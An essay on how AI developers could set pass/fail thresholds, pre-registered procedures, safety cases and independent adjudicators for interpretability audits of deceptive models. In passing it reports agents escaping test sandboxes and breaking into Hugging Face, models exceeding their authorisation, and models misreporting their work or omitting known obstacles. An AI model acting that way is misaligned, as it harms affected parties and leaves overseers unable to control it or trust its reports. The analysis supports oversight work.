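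Showing that an audit has a low false-alarm rate takes many clean controls. If an audit raises no false alarms on *n* independent clean controls, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 clean controls without a false alarm. Collecting that many clean conversations is easy, but a rule that blocks whole models needs whole models as controls, and no developer has 150 independent frontier models that it knows to be clean. A developer could test many variants of a few models, but variants share quirks, so they provide less evidence than independent models would. Lan and colleagues recommend running a simpler check first, which is to try the method on a random model or with scrambled labels. If the method still reports deception, its reports can't be relied on to distinguish deceptive models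 from clean ones.

Repeatability between auditors is a known weakness. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Raw agreement rates can also overstate repeatability. If two auditors each flag 10% of models at random, they will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both pass the same models, so 91% agreement would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two auditors can also agree because they rely on the same faulty tool.

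Causal tests check whether the thing an auditor found actually affects behaviour. In activation patching, the researcher takes a prompt that produces the behaviour and an altered prompt that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, but replaces the activation of one component, *k*, with its activation from the original prompt. If *F* measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour, the effect of the component is

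Δ(*k*) = *F*(altered prompt, with *k* replaced) − *F*(altered prompt).

A large value suggests that the component contributes to the behaviour. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of *F* can change which components look most important, and that some altered prompts push the model into unnatural states and create spurious effects. Large effects also don't prove that every component in an explanation is necessary, so the researcher has to remove each one and see whether the explanation gets worse. An alarm with a good predictive record could work without this causal evidence as long as conditions stayed the same, but the evidence gives some reason to expect the record to hold for the next model.

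Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would also want a comparison with simpler methods, such as asking the model directly. They grade interpretability work on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and on the evidence that the action helps (validation). A pass mark on most of today's measures would be very concrete but poorly validated. They also complain that much research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that the field lacks clear signals of success.

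The two 2026 papers point to different policies, however. Orgad and colleagues think practical use holds methods to a higher standard, which fits the argument that a public limit would spur better measurement. Lan and colleagues, who are writing about standards for reviewing interpretability studies rather than AI models, are more cautious. They think nobody should adopt or trust such standards until people have tested and refined them in practice, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A trial period would suit both positions fairly well. The developer would publish a limit and the model's score against it for several releases before attaching a consequence.

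### OpenAI's Tracked and Research Categories

OpenAI already ties thresholds to how mature its measurements are. Its Preparedness Framework links dangerous abilities to the safeguards they require. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for risks the company should prepare for in advance: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

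| | Tracked Categories | Research Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (deliberate underperformance); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| State of measurement | "Mature evaluations", according to OpenAI | Threat models and evaluations still in development |
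| Thresholds | High: adequate safeguards before deployment. Critical: adequate safeguards during development too | None yet |

OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, holds off on setting thresholds for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which are close to what a deception audit looks for. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it named Astra as the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The November system card for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes, applies High and Critical levels in the same three Tracked Categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company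 wrote to meet Californian and European rules, similarly describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds, while its tiers for loss of control, apart from self-improvement, "remain exploratory".

Even the mature categories don't have simple pass marks. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold. People then weigh all the evidence to decide. When they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI has sometimes treated it as if it had. That approach wouldn't work for hidden goals today, because a developer that treated a model as deceptive until an audit ruled deception out could never release anything.

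The precedent also shows a drawback of waiting, because harm can occur while a risk is still hard to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape seems to fit the category of undermining safeguards, which had no threshold, at least as well as cybersecurity, which did. A limit on internal readings probably wouldn't have prevented it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) finds no mention of interpretability or activations in the 91-page investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Henry also quotes the Google DeepMind team as admitting that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Still, OpenAI's 2025 update set no deadline for the Research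 Categories to mature, so the wait could go on indefinitely. The company has since added other protections, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model can move to the next stage.

### How long the wait might be

In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and was willing to bet on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Amodei also argued that it made no sense for governments to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do, and preferred a duty to disclose how companies use interpretability before a release. This argument is about law, and a company can set limits for itself that a legislator couldn't, but it would face the same uncertainty about what to measure.

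The goal appears to be unmet as 2027 approaches. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey still lists improving and evaluating white-box monitoring among the urgent tasks, although Anthropic's interpretability team says its plain-language tools make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Over the past year the team has moved away from its long-term attempt to understand models fully, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

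Nanda's 2025 post predicts that waiting won't produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability, unless there is a major change in methods. A footnote suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The tools have built-in errors, and it is hard to be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. Nanda isn't sure of the forecast and allows that large numbers of AI researchers could overturn it. For now, Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods, including interpretability, which is useful partly because it fails in different places from the others.

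This is a good argument against trusting a pass, but it is also an argument against waiting for near-certainty, which may never come. Thresholds for current models can work with much less certainty. A one-sided threshold mainly needs a low false-alarm rate, and auditors need clean controls to measure that rate, but not a complete theory of how the model works.

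## Committing to procedures or to qualitative criteria instead

Clean controls and model organisms take time to build, but a developer that doesn't yet know its audit's error rates can still make other commitments. It can commit to how it will carry out the audit and what it will publish, which limits its freedom to choose its evidence, or to a standard stated in words, which limits what it may conclude from that evidence. A company could sensibly make both commitments.

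### What a developer can fix without a number

A procedural commitment keeps three of the five parts of a pass/fail rule (the measure, the test inputs and the date) and drops the limit and the consequence. For an interpretability audit, a developer could fix:

- the tools, including the recipe for any tool that researchers must fit to the new model
- the test inputs, or the method for drawing them
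- who carries out the audit, and what they know about the model beforehand
- how much effort they spend, in hours, computing budget or number of sessions
- which version of the model they examine, and how many earlier versions they have already examined
- what the developer publishes, whatever the result
- how it records departures from the plan

The effort put into an audit is easy to overlook, but it affects how likely the audit is to find a fault. If an investigator has a 10% chance of finding a particular hidden fault in any one session, five independent sessions have a 41% chance of finding it, and thirty have a 96% chance. If the auditors report only that they found nothing, a reader can't tell whether they ran five sessions or thirty.

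### PREP-Eval, phase by phase

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out what they believe is the first comprehensive step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations. It is partly a response to system cards. They complain that the largest developers give very little information about why they chose the benchmarks they report, or whether they ran others and left them out. Their remedy is pre-registration, borrowed from fields such as medicine and psychology, where researchers deposit a plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data.

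The protocol has six phases. Take again the company that plans to run a deception probe on a model due in June.

In phase 1 the team writes down why it is evaluating the model, what exactly it will evaluate, and which resources and risks it expects. Carro and colleagues separate a project's purpose from its technical objectives. Here the purpose is to decide whether to release the model, and the technical objective is to estimate the share of conversations that the probe flags. An interpretability audit can estimate this share accurately and still provide little evidence about whether release is safe. The company should therefore also write down which kinds of deception it expects the probe to catch, and which it doesn't.

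In Phase 2, the design phase, the team surveys the available methods, picks some and justifies the choice, then specifies the analysis and the main figure it will produce, which the protocol's designers call the estimator. The probe can't exist yet, so the company registers how it will be built: the training examples, the rule for choosing a layer, and the cut-off. For an SAE, it would also need to name the people who will label the features and keep them from seeing the results while labeling. For natural language readouts, it would fix the judge and the scoring guide. The design would also list the model organisms and clean controls that the auditors will examine alongside the real model.

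In phase 3 the team drafts a timeline and budget, collects comments, and registers the plan publicly or privately. Private registration is useful because test conversations published in March could end up in the June model's training data. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of the plan in March and the plan itself after the audit, and anyone could then check that the two match.

Carro and colleagues worry about covert "post-registration", in which a team runs the evaluation first and registers the plan afterwards. They propose outside feedback as a partial remedy, since a team that has already run the evaluation can't easily adopt a reviewer's changes. The risk is larger for an interpretability audit when the developer monitors the model's internals during training, so the plan ought to list every internal reading the team has already seen.

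Phase 4 covers pilots, full data collection and cleaning. The team may adjust the plan after a pilot as long as it documents the change. The protocol's designers also suggest saying in advance which tests will track progress during development and which the team will save for the finished model. In an audit, this would stop the company from quietly auditing snapshot after snapshot until one looks good. The company would also have to show that it audited the model it later released. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). Anthropic built it to defend against tampering, but auditors might also be able to use it.

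Phase 5, the analysis, begins with open exploration, after which the team may change its analysis plan. Exploration is much of the point of looking inside a model, since nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter. But letting the team change its plan afterward seems to restore the freedom that pre-registration removes, so the sensible course is to report planned and exploratory findings separately and to treat a surprising feature as a lead until causal tests support it.

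In phase 6, the final phase, the team draws conclusions, reviews how the process went, and decides what to do next, which may be more training, further evaluation or deployment. It then files a final report that explains every departure from the registered plan. But none of the protocol's listed tasks requires the team to register beforehand which result would lead to which decision.

There is little evidence so far that the protocol works. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, but five are existing studies that they rewrote to fit the template, and the sixth is hypothetical. These cases show that the template can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not that teams who use it report more honestly. Carro and colleagues also note that the UK AI Security Institute uses pre-registration and has found that it speeds up the work without lowering quality, so pre-registration is at least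 feasible. They intend the protocol for frontier developers too, but expect it to be particularly useful to small and medium-sized teams without an established evaluation process.

### Anthropic's goal for alignment assessments

Anthropic has already tried a procedural goal for audits that use interpretability. In February 2026 it published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets on which it would grade itself in public. It said that these were not hard commitments. One target, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was due on 1 October. (The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.)

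Under this goal, Anthropic would run systematic alignment assessments that used both interpretability and other techniques. It aimed to use interpretability to add "meaningful signal" beyond behavioural methods. It would also attack its own arguments for the models' alignment, probably by running the assessments on models it had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic would do the assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in the previous Risk Report. For internal models, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could allow temporary use before the assessment was complete, and usually would.

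On 19 October Anthropic graded the goal and retired it.

| What Anthropic promised | Its confidence beforehand | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Moderate | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards |
| Test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably with model organisms | High, apart from interpretability | Done and published in Risk Reports, but less extensively than intended |
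| Check a sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | Moderate | Done at first, then dropped as a routine because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed |
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Moderate | Done; this promise continues |

The shortfall is in tests on model organisms, which matter most for thresholds. Without them, an audit has no measured detection rate, however much interpretability evidence a system card contains. Nobody can say how large the shortfall was, because Anthropic had promised to be thorough without saying how many model organisms that meant.

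Another goal on the same roadmap shows how a developer can avoid this. Anthropic had promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards, the internal method won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic still judged its own result, but it had named the comparison beforehand, so readers can see what counted as success. Similarly, the company could promise to test the audit on twenty model organisms built by a separate team and publish the result for each. This would fix the amount of testing in advance without setting a numerical threshold for the model.

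Anthropic says it retired the goal to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment, and that it will publish more of its thinking. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) also pledges to try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't execute them. Outsiders can't tell whether the retirement is consistent with that pledge, because the company announced the shortfall and the change of mind in the same paragraph. In its favour, it logged the retirement with a date and volunteered the shortfall, both of which a record of departures should include.

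Anthropic also continued the practice after retiring the goal. Its November system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 contained more systematic interpretability figures than earlier cards. Anthropic evidently has its own reasons for doing this work, but its roadmap no longer includes a goal that would oblige it to do the same for the next model.

### Stage reviews, and results that nobody has to act on

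In November 2026, OpenAI described a procedure with three stages. In the research stage, it trains and tests a model inside sealed environments. In the internal deployment stage, employees use the model for practical work. The third stage is external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI depends heavily on containment because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. After that, employees may connect the model to more of the internet, to Slack and to the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for attempts to get round restrictions or leak data. An interpretability audit would therefore be especially useful at the first review, just before the company starts to trust the model with this access.

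At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It has committed to holding this review, but in its description it doesn't specify a result that would make a model fail. The company may also bring these decisions to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations on safeguards, and leadership can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee.

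The main objection to procedural commitments is that a developer can carry out every promised step and then ignore the result. Anthropic's policy has this gap. The company promises to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed the policy, but that check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass it after releasing a model that its own auditors had advised against.

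But a published result is much harder to ignore than an unpublished one. In the earlier example, each of five independent measures catches the faulty model 80% of the time. If the company has promised to publish all five results, readers will see at least three failures in 94% of cases. A sound model that passes each measure 90% of the time would show three or more failures less than 1% of the time. Outsiders can therefore tell the two models apart fairly well, even though the procedure contains no threshold. Real measures would overlap, so the gap between the two models would be smaller.

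Even so, readers can only object. If customers and regulators don't care, or can't interpret the results, the company loses little by going ahead. A developer could also promise to respond in writing to certain findings. If the auditors reported evidence of deliberate concealment, for instance, a named executive would have to explain publicly, before the release, why the company was proceeding. The company would still make the decision, but if it released without an explanation, outsiders could see that it had broken its promise.

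### The "strong argument" standard

A qualitative criterion goes further than a procedure because it specifies what the evidence must establish. The best-known example is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that the company rewrote as version 3.0 in February 2026. The wording of its misalignment criterion has barely changed since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). In July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the criterion applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. The developer of such a system should make a "strong argument" that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely.

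The argument can be simple at first and rest mostly on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of evidence: internal restrictions and code review, tests showing that the model couldn't sabotage anything unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. An interpretability audit would mainly supply the last kind.

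The standard rises once AI can dramatically accelerate research. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This is a problem for current audits, in which an investigator built on Claude reads the internal states of another Claude model. To meet the higher standard, a developer would have to show that the investigator can be trusted, perhaps by having humans or an unrelated model repeat a sample of its work.

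Anthropic states its criteria in words because it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It had already found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges in the policy, is that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks the best long-term solution is for third parties to judge the arguments. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate.

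Anthropic also hasn't firmly committed to the standard, which is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For misalignment, it expects to keep meeting the standard but offers no guarantee. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors if all of them can make strong arguments. The conditions for a delay look hard to meet at present, since OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

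### How a safety case organises the argument

Requiring a "strong argument" leaves the argument's structure mostly unspecified. In a safety case, the format Grosse's 2024 sketch used for a hypothetical model, the developer states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Readers can then dispute one claim at a time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August has this form. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment which affects the model's behaviour generally, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Four supporting arguments lie beneath it:

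- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training these particular models received produced it.
- It is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

Interpretability evidence belongs mainly in the last argument. If researchers found that natural language readouts were often wrong, a reader could discount that argument and see what the other three still support.

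The structure also makes it easier to see a weakness that would be hidden in a general statement of confidence. The overall judgment is "very unlikely", but none of the four arguments supports more than "unlikely" by itself. The stronger conclusion follows only if the arguments are reasonably independent. They may not be, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably comes in part from earlier assessments of the same kind. If these assessments all miss the same kind of problem, the first and last arguments both fail.

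OpenAI's safety cases are at an earlier stage. The company doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In a complementary pilot, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will examine four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that a single discovery could refute it. The last would depend most on interpretability if models stopped writing down their reasoning.

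### Reading the words to suit the reader

The main objection to qualitative criteria is that people who want to release a model can read them generously. Even careful phrases can be read in very different ways. Anthropic's sixth claim is that catastrophic harm from unnoticed general misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 2% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a risk of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Another reader takes the same words to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%, more than seven times as much. A safety case therefore needs to attach a range of probabilities to each phrase.

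Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows the problem in practice. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. On 5 November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Four days later, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it was uncertain but didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research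 is heading. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

This example complicates the objection, though, because the threshold contains a number, "double", and Anthropic has still had to clarify it twice. In April it explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because a numerical threshold is only as firm as the measurement behind it, a limit on an interpretability score of doubtful construct validity would leave readers similar room to disagree.

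A developer can reduce that room without setting a number by saying in advance what would defeat its argument. For example, it could commit to withdrawing its claim that a model doesn't conceal its actions if two auditors, working separately, both conclude that internal readings from real use show the model planning to hide something. The auditors would still need judgment, but the developer could no longer decide, after seeing such a finding, that its argument was still strong. A one-sided threshold like this, stated in words, suits natural language readouts well because a single clear case can be more informative than an average score.

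### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the clearest recent case of a qualitative standard stopping a frontier model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Both reasons concern behaviour, and OpenAI did not cite any reading of the model's internals.

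Jain's phrase suggests a limit that existed before the results came in, but there is no public evidence of one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports tests of deception in coding tasks, of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken, and of whether it obeys warnings. Those results gave the company a baseline, and it said publicly that the new model fell below it. But neither Jain's explanation nor the press accounts give a score that the model had to reach. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was then rewriting, sets its High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities, not for honesty. OpenAI may have had an internal limit, but most likely people looked at the regressions and judged them too large.

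They may well have been right. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its work is a bad product, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons for the decision. That makes it weaker evidence for safety standards in particular. A hidden goal that never bothered customers would be a harder test of the company's judgment.

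The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes it harder to tell what standard OpenAI applied. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The two decisions can be consistent, since the new regression may have been much smaller and OpenAI did not report a matching decline in respect for authorisation. But a rule that no model may be worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its work would have blocked both models, while a rule against releasing models that declined in both areas might have blocked only GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had published either rule in September, outsiders could have checked the November release against it.

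## Leaving the verdict to an independent adjudicator

OpenAI judged its own evidence both when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could instead commit in advance to letting an independent adjudicator decide, without specifying how to weigh the evidence. The adjudicator could discount a bad score because the probe was poor, or act on one alarming readout that no rule covers. This flexibility is useful while the measurements are immature, and the adjudicator would exercise it instead of the developer.

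An independent adjudicator can improve the decision without being a better scientist than the developer. Suppose a model has probability *p* of a hidden fault that would do harm *H*, and that delaying its release would cause a loss *D*. If everyone's interests count equally, releasing it makes sense only when *pH* < *D*, or *p* < *D*/*H*. If the harm is 50 times the loss from delay, the limit is 2%. But a developer that bears all of that loss and only a tenth of the harm benefits from releasing at any probability up to 20%. The developer and an adjudicator who weighs everyone's interests equally could therefore agree that the chance of a fault is 10% and still reach opposite decisions. However, an adjudicator whom people blame for disasters but never for delays will tend to block models that should be released.

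### Commenting, publishing and blocking

A body that reviews an audit may have the power to give the developer its opinion, to publish that opinion even if the developer objects, or to block the model from going ahead. Only a body that can block the model is an adjudicator in the full sense, although publication can put considerable pressure on a company.

Until recently, outside reviewers often needed the developer's permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's August argument on similar terms. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any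 part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Comments alone can still have some effect. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. When METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews together in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes covered in the updated review.

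On 15 October, Anthropic gave METR much more freedom under an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

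A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside assessors. The terms below come from the announcement as thezvi quotes it, from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
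| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | Covers one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Uses interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

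Goodfire has the task closest to an interpretability audit, but its role, which thezvi thinks looks much like contract work for OpenAI, is the least like an adjudicator's. If Transluce concluded that an internal model was unsafe to release, its restriction would prevent it from publishing that conclusion while the model remained internal, which is when a public warning would be most useful.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if a finding bears on a release, the delay may mean that readers learn about it only after the release.

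### Whether anyone can stop a release

None of the terms published by Anthropic or OpenAI gives an evaluator the power to block a release, so an evaluator has to persuade someone who has that power. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Transluce's findings could therefore lead to a release being blocked, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and doesn't have to follow Transluce's advice.

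The European Union has the strongest outside power. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, those measures include restricting a model's availability on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

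But the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval before they release a general-purpose model, so the Office would normally act after the release. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and an unvalidated probe score probably wouldn't be enough by itself. Outside the EU, even government testers may depend on a company's goodwill for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

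Under the current arrangements, a developer could still give an outsider a veto by contract, but neither company has announced such an agreement.

### What an adjudicator would need to see

An adjudicator who can't examine the model has little use for a veto. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where evaluators see only outputs, from grey-box access to some internals and white-box access to everything, including the ability to retrain the model. An adjudicator would need at least grey-box access to rerun a probe, and white-box access to build its own model organisms. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access may suit cases where a release decision depends on the evaluation, as it would here.

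Evaluators often get much less access, and they get it late. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An adjudicator who arrives in the last week also couldn't know which internal readings the developer had already used to choose among snapshots.

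Access is better under the new arrangements but still has gaps. METR's team at Anthropic can't routinely see the model's architecture, because its members may also work with competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The stakes of an interpretability audit might often justify it, since it is hard to check a probe without knowing what part of the network it reads.

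The limits are tighter at OpenAI. Assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. A reviewer can publish an inconclusive finding, but an adjudicator has to decide whether it counts as a pass or a fail. The contract should settle this beforehand, and unless it makes a fail the default, the developer can pass by withholding access.

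Companies are reasonably cautious, because outsiders could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably manage this risk. Evaluators can run tools on a model's internals through a controlled interface without holding the weights, and companies can give them temporary accounts or have them read documents on site. METR (2026) describes its own precautions, which include sorting information into six levels of confidentiality.

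### Who pays, who chooses and who is qualified

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The two companies also run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*), so an Accenture team that blocked a Claude release would be hurting one of its parent company's partners. A group of evaluators has published an open letter saying that evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

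METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. But an unpaid evaluator may still depend on the company for future access. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a broader assessment, and OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends.

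The choice of adjudicator matters as much as the payment. A company that can sound out several candidates and appoint the most lenient regains the freedom it would have if it chose among five probes after seeing their scores. The remedy is similar too. The adjudicator is named before anyone can predict the result and serves a fixed term, and the company has no right to dismiss it over an unwelcome verdict.

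There may be few adjudicators to choose from. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports this worry. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described in their report as significantly worse than that of humans. More money should help eventually. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five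 years. An adjudicator could also take on a narrower question that six people could plausibly answer, such as whether one audit supports one claim.

### The adjudicator's own standard

Qualified people with full access will sometimes disagree. A panel helps if its members make independent mistakes. For example, if three experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. But experts may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and evidence about the model can't settle that.

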